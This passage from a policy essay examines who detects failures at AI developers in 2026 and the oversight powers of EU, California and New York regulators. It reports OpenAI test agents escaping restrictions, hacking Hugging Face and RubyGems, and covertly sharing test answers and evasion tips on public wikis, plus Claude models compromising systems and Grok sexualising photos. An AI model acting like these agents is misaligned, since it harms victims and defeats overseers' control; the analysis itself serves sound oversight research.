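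A regulator's lack of tests or access also looks easier to fix than its unwillingness to act. The EPA found more cheating within weeks of changing its tests, and inspectors in Iraq found a weapons programme within months of gaining the right to go anywhere. BaFin and the Fed have reorganised but have not yet shown comparable results, and it won't be clear whether their staff will act sooner until another large company is in trouble.

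### Why famous cases flatter outsiders

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor sample for judging who usually finds dangerous faults. Suppose inspectors quietly correct 95 of every 100 dangerous faults and the other five become scandals, four of which outsiders expose. Anyone who studied only the scandals would conclude that outsiders find 80% of dangerous faults, when they find 4%.

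Inspectors' successes are easy to overlook. An NRC employee quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and described some of the discoveries as significant for safety. Hardly anyone outside the industry will have heard of them. Bank supervision is even less visible, because the Fed's warnings are confidential. If a bank obeys one and survives, the public may never learn that it was in danger.

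The same bias also hides the failures of outsiders. A short seller who wrongly accuses an honest company, or a road test that finds nothing unusual, rarely attracts much attention. So the cases are good evidence of how officials come to miss problems, but almost no evidence of how often they do. At US nuclear plants, inspection reports will soon include fewer of the minor problems inspectors catch, because the NRC has raised the threshold for writing them up, though the plants must still fix them.

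## How failures at AI developers have come to light

Frontier developers have a much shorter record of public failure than banks or nuclear plants, and most of it dates from 2026. Eight cases from January to September of that year are known in enough detail to judge who noticed the problem first, where the proof came from and what officials did. Outsiders were the first to notice most of these problems. But the best documented case, the break-in at Hugging Face, also shows how much a developer can see that outsiders can't.

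### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were looking for answers to the test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

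Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses language models to search security data for unusual signals. Several such signals together revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. When it told the public on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was.

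Many victims would have been less able than Hugging Face to investigate the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers. They then used a model that anyone can download and ran it on their own machines. The agents also used accounts on four other online services during the incident. In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had found these cases in its own review and was notifying the services' owners.

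OpenAI did not at first suspect its own agents of the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, according to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which its agents were by then attacking too. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which reconstructs the sequence from a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) writes that this was how OpenAI realised the two incidents were one. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

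On 24 July Reuters reported that OpenAI had recognised its own agent's role only after Hugging Face's announcement, according to people familiar with the investigation. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it, Hugging Face had already called the FBI. Four sources also told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The Straits Times also ran the story, under the title *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

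OpenAI's account differs in places. A spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. Reuters' sources dated the companies' first communication about the hack to around 20 July, three days later than OpenAI does. Both dates could be right, since a customer's enquiry is different from a discussion of who was responsible. OpenAI's statement of 21 July also credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This is accurate for the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI, and the company needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the link with the earlier break-in.

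Even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably have found the break-in eventually, because the stolen credentials would have led its investigators to it. But the agents could have stayed in Hugging Face's systems for nine days instead of three, until OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had missed better chances to prevent the attack. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a piece of internal software, investigators discovered that agents had taken control of it. The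 investigators took the software offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the messages between agents mattered. As at Davis-Besse, people close to the problem saw signs of it but did not understand them.

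OpenAI also had a better monitoring system that it was not using during the tests. After the incident, it ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the agents' behaviour and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left its product safeguards off so that it could measure what the models could do. That is a sensible reason not to block a model's actions, but monitoring them without blocking them would presumably not have spoiled the measurement.

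No outsider could have seen these warnings. The public knows about them because OpenAI published them on 26 August, in a report it had promised while under intense scrutiny. The same is true of the agents' attack on OpenAI itself, in which Sabin notes they were able to read 956 stored secrets. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, people outside the company might never have heard about it.

Outsiders checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They could examine evidence that Hugging Face didn't have, but only because OpenAI gave them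 access.

### What officials did about it

No official seems to have noticed the incident before the victim did. The FBI learned of it from Hugging Face, and the states acted after OpenAI's public admission. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

California announced a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the company took responsibility. It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State,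 not the Wild West*, 2026).

The early warnings are important because of the word "knowingly". A company whose staff had watched its agents get out in May is in a different position from one that had no idea they could. The obvious public evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report, so the state's case may depend a good deal on the company's candour. Other developers may decide to publish less, unless a law requires them to publish or they expect someone else to reveal the facts anyway.

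Whether or not SB 53 covered the incident, California was clearly willing to act, and it moved much faster than BaFin did over Wirecard. Its weakness was having to wait for someone to tell it there was something to investigate.

After the break-in, U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan later said that the company had refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Outside researchers did find more cases.

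### Agents that left traces on the open web

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, began searching the internet for other AI agents that had got around their restrictions. They had an AI model list the kinds of website such an agent might be able to write on, which included old wikis. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that in late August the pair found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents used the site to swap answers to a timed research test and tips for getting around their restrictions.

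The researchers then had to work out whose agents these were. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* sets out their evidence. Many agents had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The strongest evidence was that people began visiting the wiki from internet addresses registered to OpenAI on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. The researchers could not see the agents' internal reasoning or find out whether the task was part of training or a test. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident.

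The outside researchers told the public about the strange wiki pages, which OpenAI had not done. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator had spotted the pages on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. OpenAI's staff were apparently the first to understand what the pages were, about two months before the researchers. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in the meantime, does not explicitly mention the wiki.

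Two insiders told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four said that efforts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents, and it has promised a framework for reporting them.

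European officials may have known before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it received the report. The EU's AI Act generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If OpenAI counted the 15 days from its employees' first visits to the site, the Commission would have received the report by 6 July, and a reporting duty would have worked without help from outsiders. If OpenAI sent the report only after the researchers had published, it would be better described as a response to exposure.

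The discovery set off a wider search. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had identified further sites where agents had posted messages and shared data. Within hours of the first story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that he and other volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, one of them a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Nobody has independently confirmed much of this. The volunteers have not tied most of the new sites to any company, because they can read what the agents posted but cannot tell who was running them.

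Wiedermann-Möller's more serious finding was evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to the site's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts reviewed his findings and judged them consistent with the agents' known behaviour, though nobody found evidence that this attempt had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report does describe an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file it needed, but the researchers say the probing went beyond what the company had described.

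*OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reports that the agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its agents were responsible only after Nightingale had worked it out. If so, this is the clearest example in the record of a developer depending on outsiders to learn what its own models had done. The attack came about two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might have tightened its controls in time if it had discovered the attack promptly.

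In these searches, a few people with AI tools found in days what a company with far better records had missed or kept to itself. But they could find only agents that had left traces on public websites, and they knew what to search for because the first cases were already public.

### What Anthropic and government testers reported

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had compromised the systems of three organisations during security tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access they were not meant to have. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to conceal anything. Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in that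 one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

A count of who detected each incident first credits Anthropic with its own four, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them before a reporter did. But the timing suggests that the news from Hugging Face played a part. A developer that reads about a rival's agents breaking out has reason to search its own records, and admitting a problem is easier when a competitor has just admitted a worse one. If Hugging Face had repaired its servers in July and told no one, Anthropic might have kept its own incidents private or found them later, though nobody outside the company can say how much later.

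UK government testers were the first to report a separate incident involving a Claude model, the only one of the eight cases that officials brought to light. They were testing a model rather than enforcing a law, and they work with developers largely by agreement. The case therefore supports giving public bodies technical skill and access, whether or not those bodies can punish developers.

### Grok's images and a disputed promise

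Outsiders noticed two earlier problems immediately because the evidence was public. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to make them appear nearly undressed. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, where the people in the photographs, other users and journalists could see them. Governments protested, xAI restricted the feature, and authorities in California, Britain and the EU opened investigations within weeks.

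Fire-alarm oversight worked about as well as it can here. The victims knew who had been harmed and by which product, and could prove both with a screenshot. But the alarm came only after Grok had published the images, and nobody could take back the copies. An inspector might have prevented the harm by asking xAI, before release, how it had tested the feature for this obvious misuse.

In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI over the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. This accusation was much harder to settle from public evidence. OpenAI denies it, so the case should be recorded as an allegation and may not be a failure.

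### Counting the cases

The table gives one row to each case and credits whoever first noticed the problem, even if they did not understand it.

| Case (2026) | First detector | Main source of proof | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised Grok images, January | People in the photographs and other users | The public images | Investigations in California, Britain and the EU |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February (OpenAI denies a breach) | The Midas Project | OpenAI's published documents, which did not settle it | California would not confirm or deny an investigation |
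| Probing of Hugging Face, May | Independent researcher, though OpenAI says it had disclosed the event | Traces on Hugging Face, which outside experts reviewed | None known |
| RubyGems attack, May | Nightingale, as regards OpenAI's role | Traces that Nightingale found | None known |
| German wiki, May to July | A moderator, who took it for spam | Edit history and visitors' addresses; OpenAI's confirmation | European Commission received a report, date undisclosed |
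| Hugging Face break-in, July | Hugging Face | Both companies' records | State subpoenas and California's lawsuit |
| Four Claude incidents disclosed July to September | Anthropic | Anthropic's records | None known |
| Separate Claude incident | UK government testers | The testers' report | The testers are themselves officials |

Outsiders were the first to uncover the failure in six of the eight cases (75%), while the developer and officials were first in one each. That percentage depends heavily on how one counts. OpenAI was probably the first to understand what was happening on the German wiki, and crediting it lowers the outsiders' share to five in eight. Counting Anthropic's four incidents separately as well lowers it to five in eleven, or 45%. Alternatively, treating the four cases involving OpenAI's agents as a single failure to control them would leave five cases, three of them credited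 to outsiders.

Officials account for at most one case under any of these rules, and no enforcement office found any of the cases. This result is more robust than the percentage, but it is unsurprising because the laws are so new and officials had no routine access to developers' systems. Before the break-in, OpenAI's records contained three warnings that an inspector with access could have read.

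No whistleblower appears in the table as first detector either. Insiders contributed later, when people familiar with the investigations told Reuters how long OpenAI had taken to notice the Hugging Face break-in and that it had kept quiet about the wiki. The public documents showed neither fact at the time. Counting only first detectors therefore understates what insiders contributed. The table also omits disputes that are mainly about judgement or motive, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

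The biggest gap is the failures that nobody has found. In mid-August the public still did not know that OpenAI's agents had occupied the wiki, attacked RubyGems or probed Hugging Face's servers in May, although all three had happened by early July. These three of the eight cases came out only because somebody went looking, and the search has probably not found everything.

The cases also do not show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, because the researchers were searching for behaviour they had already seen from OpenAI's agents in the earlier incidents. Another developer's agents might choose different names and websites, which would make them harder to recognise.

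### Checking the same companies twice

A New York City law on hiring software offers a rare chance to see what complaints miss. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, mainly by waiting for complaints.

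The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this enforcement in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, about three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also examined 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

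The low number of complaints, two, is unsurprising because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software or a person turned her down. The legally required notice would tell her, but if the employer illegally omits it, she does not learn that she has a reason to complain.

The gap between the department's one instance and the auditors' 17 is more troubling, because the department had investigated. Both examined the same companies, so the gap probably came from differences in skill, effort or how strictly they read the law. If all 17 instances were real violations, the department caught about 6% of them. Its share would be higher if some were not, since the auditors called them only potential violations and no court has ruled on them. One company may also account for several instances, so the figures do not mean that half of the 32 companies broke the law.

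Even if the auditors made many mistakes, the department missed far more violations than it found. It received only two complaints in two years. Sending officials to check would have been much better than relying on complaints, but only if those officials could recognize a violation. An AI office that compared every safety framework with the matching release report could raise the Midas Project's questions on its own. To answer them, it would need staff who can judge whether a vaguely described test was the one the company had promised.

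## What officials may demand from AI developers, and with what staff

The New York City officials who reviewed 32 companies had the authority to do so, but recognised few of the possible violations that auditors later found. Overseeing a frontier developer also takes legal powers and skilled staff, and so far no government has enough of both. The European Commission has very wide powers over AI models but has barely begun to use them. Britain's official testers are skilled but cannot compel a company to do anything. California has taken a developer to court, but mainly under laws much older than its frontier AI law.

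### The EU's access to models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. These developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, have outside experts test their models, monitor the models once they are on the market, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

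Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Officials do not have to suspect a violation first. In the example of the skipped biological test, they could ask for the finished model's test log. The company would have to admit that there was no log or risk a fine for a false answer.

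The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself or have independent experts do so, either when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance or in order to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. A risk investigation may begin with a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The law thus gives outside experts a formal way to prompt an investigation, and officials should find an alert easier to believe than a newspaper story. But the panel's members don't work inside the companies, so they too need some way to hear about problems.

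The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, gives officials unusually deep access. They may ask for the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with at least as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what they do. A company that could see the officials' questions might prepare its next model for them, much as Volkswagen prepared its cars for laboratory emissions tests.

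If the AI Office finds a violation or a serious risk, Article 93 allows it to make a developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an urgent case, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

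However, officials cannot tell from testing a model whether its developer tested it. The July rules give them access to the model and the machines it runs on, but not to the safety team's messages. They would have to ask for the log under Article 91 to discover a skipped test.

### Visits and interviews

Neither these articles nor the July rules give officials a right to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff about a model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does allow the Commission to inspect a large platform's premises, copy its records, ask for explanations of its algorithms, and interview people who agree to talk. Officials may also have broader powers over finished AI products such as chatbots, because general EU product law lets authorities make unannounced visits.

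The Commission does use such powers elsewhere. In December 2025, it carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland in a case against the online retailer Temu under its rules on foreign subsidies, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu also failed to comply with several requests for documents. So an inspection doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it gives officials another way to get records when a company responds poorly to written requests.

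A right of entry would be of limited use for AI because most frontier developers do their research in the United States. The Commission could search an Irish subsidiary but not a laboratory in San Francisco. A right to question employees might be more useful. Any of the five people who knew about the skipped test could describe it in a ten-minute video call, but at present the company does not have to make them available.

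### What a European fine could deter

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%, but even 3% greatly changes the payoffs in the inspection game.

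A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If it would gain €10 million by skipping a test, the rate of checking needed to deter it is 10/310, or about 3%. The rate is 91% when the fine is $1 million and the gain is $10 million. If the developer expects the Commission to impose only a tenth of the maximum, the required rate rises from 3% to 25%. Which of those two rates is closer to the truth will stay uncertain until the AI Office has fined somebody.

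Officials also cannot yet enforce the Act for some models, because developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

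The AI Office now has formal powers, but it still prefers to talk first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". In these private discussions, officials review a developer's safety practices and suggest improvements. This is a reasonable way to begin with a new law and a fast-changing technology, because engineers may explain more in a conversation than lawyers would in a formal reply. But outsiders can't tell whether a dialogue has fixed a serious problem or continued for a year without progress.

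The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies had received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. Much of this first round therefore concerned copyright and transparency and had little to do with dangerous models.

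On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the break-ins by their agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed this to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

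Her admission is good evidence that officials still depended on outsiders three months after their powers began. It does not show that the powers are useless, because the AI Office had hardly used them. If the answers to its November questions reveal incidents that no journalist or researcher had found, officials will already depend less on outsiders.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. Some lawyers think it does not apply until a model is on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company might challenge that reading in court. Even if the official is right, the AI Office would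 gain authority over such a test only after an escaped model had affected the EU market.

### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, but most do not work on dangerous models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office's AI safety unit has just over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

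The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills all the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027, 49 fewer than recommended. The gap is probably larger, because not all of them will be supervising models. The AI Office has also taken on more work, including chatbots and other products made by the developer of the underlying model.

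The EU AI Office has had trouble recruiting staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the office's employees had moved within a year to the UK's testing body, which had started with more than twice as much money. Developers also want to hire officials who can read test logs, at salaries the Commission can't match.

### California's reports

Under SB 53, one state office receives incident reports and another brings lawsuits. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers and members of the public can use the same reporting portal,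 which belongs to the office's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could be valuable, since outsiders see almost nothing of internal use. But the company writes them, and they may leave out awkward details that an inspector would look for in the underlying records.

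The reporting rules, as published on Counsel Stack, require the office to review developers' incident reports but let it choose whether to review reports from the public. They don't give the office a right to demand more information, visit a developer or question its staff. If a report is vague, the office can ask a follow-up question, but these rules don't require the company to answer. The Attorney General, however, can issue a subpoena.

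Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is justified, because a description of a security weakness could help a future thief. But the exemption also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether the state received a report or acted on it. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, with the incidents anonymised and combined. When only a few companies are reporting, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to stop readers from guessing which one was involved.

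### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face break-in

The state said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The explanation lies in how the law defines a critical safety incident. It recognises four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury;
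- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, which rules out the first and third kinds. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and the known damage was far below that. The break-in could most plausibly count as deception, because the agents did get round OpenAI's restrictions. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking skills rather than deception. Somebody would also have to show that the agents' behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely, a condition vague enough for a company to dispute.

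A threshold like this spares officials many trivial reports, but it may also keep them from hearing about the near misses that would warn them of a disaster. Aviation and nuclear regulators learn much of what they know from events in which nobody died.

The state's lawsuit shows how much a wider reporting rule might reveal. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed. The four cases involving OpenAI's agents in the previous section would be only about 5% of the total, if each counts as one of the 80. The comparison is loose, since many of the 80 may have been minor and the state and the researchers may count incidents differently. Still, officials who could demand an answer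 learned of far more incidents than all the outsiders together, although they began asking only after Hugging Face had made its break-in public.

The suit relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Those laws let the state sue despite the gap in SB 53, but they did not require OpenAI to tell the state anything in July.

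Both the state and OpenAI now want to change SB 53. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend how reporting could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the experts he appointed proposed that developers report more kinds of incident and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature can take up these recommendations when it returns on 7 December.

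A shorter deadline would help only with incidents that the company has noticed, because the deadline runs from discovery. It would not have produced an earlier report of the RubyGems attack, since OpenAI reportedly did not know its agents were responsible. OpenAI has proposed a more direct remedy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security. This rule may suit OpenAI, but it would have applied to the warnings OpenAI missed.

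### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers can already register. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By the earlier formula, even a $3 million fine would deter a violation worth $10 million only if officials checked at least 77% of the time.

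The state has given the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to handling confidential records and asking companies difficult questions, which gives it an advantage over an emergency office that mostly receives reports. But experience with bank accounts won't help much in judging a biological test, so the new office will need to hire people with different skills.

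| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report | Serious incidents, generally within 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Officials may demand | Documents, other information, access to the model | Records by subpoena in an investigation | Registration and published frameworks |
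| Right to enter premises or interview staff | None for models | None under SB 53 | None known |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who does the work | AI Office, with 71 people in its two main units | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |

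Illinois has a similar law that also requires outside audits. The legislators who wrote the three state laws do not think those laws are enough. In September they jointly urged developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development that third parties could verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

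### Testers without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute may understand frontier models better than any regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to leave AI companies, and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, roughly a ninth as much.

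The British institute has no enforcement powers, and developers give it access voluntarily. This has worked surprisingly well. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model while the European Commission, which was about to receive legal powers, was still holding meetings about access. Developers may find it easier to admit testers who can't fine them, and they get skilled testing in return.

A developer can refuse access, delay it until after a release, or offer a version of the model that is less capable than the one its own engineers use. The institute's staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and the Mint columnist writes that they voice their worries in private. They may find a serious problem but be unable to warn the public or order the company to fix it.

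The columnist would solve this by giving the institute real authority. Companies could become more guarded in the short run, but they would no longer choose what the testers see. A smaller change would be to keep the testers separate and require them to report serious findings to a regulator that can act. Companies might still hold back, but the testers would keep some of their trust because they would not impose fines themselves.

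### The case for supervision

Supervision would give one body both information about developers and authority over them. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a law that would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation.

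Officials would then decide case by case what to do. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later saw a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills argues that this suits a field where many of the gravest risks are still speculative. A legislature would not have to guess today which safety test will matter in three years, and officials could learn about a model's new ability before the company released it.

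Supervision would handle the skipped biological test better than current laws do, because an official who attended release meetings would have several chances to hear that the team had run out of time, and could ask for the test before the release.

Wills concedes that supervision has several drawbacks. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies can offer them much better-paid jobs. Their discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. They may use their powers too aggressively and block useful inventions, or gradually extend their attention to minor matters. Their files would also attract spies and criminals.

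I think discretion is the hardest of these problems to solve. A government can raise salaries, restrict which jobs officials take next, and leave the most sensitive material on the company's own computers. But a supervisor needs enough freedom to delay a model's release for reasons no statute foresaw, and a hostile politician could use the same freedom to punish a company. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of discretion and were too slow to use it. A partial remedy is to let supervisors obtain information freely but require written reasons and a quick court review whenever they stop a release.

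*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, starts from a more cautious position. It warns that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, the state first gathers evidence from companies, then uses it to write better laws later. This approach limits the harm a foolish or vindictive official can do. It works less well when the evidence the state most needs falls below the reporting threshold, and the guide says California must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

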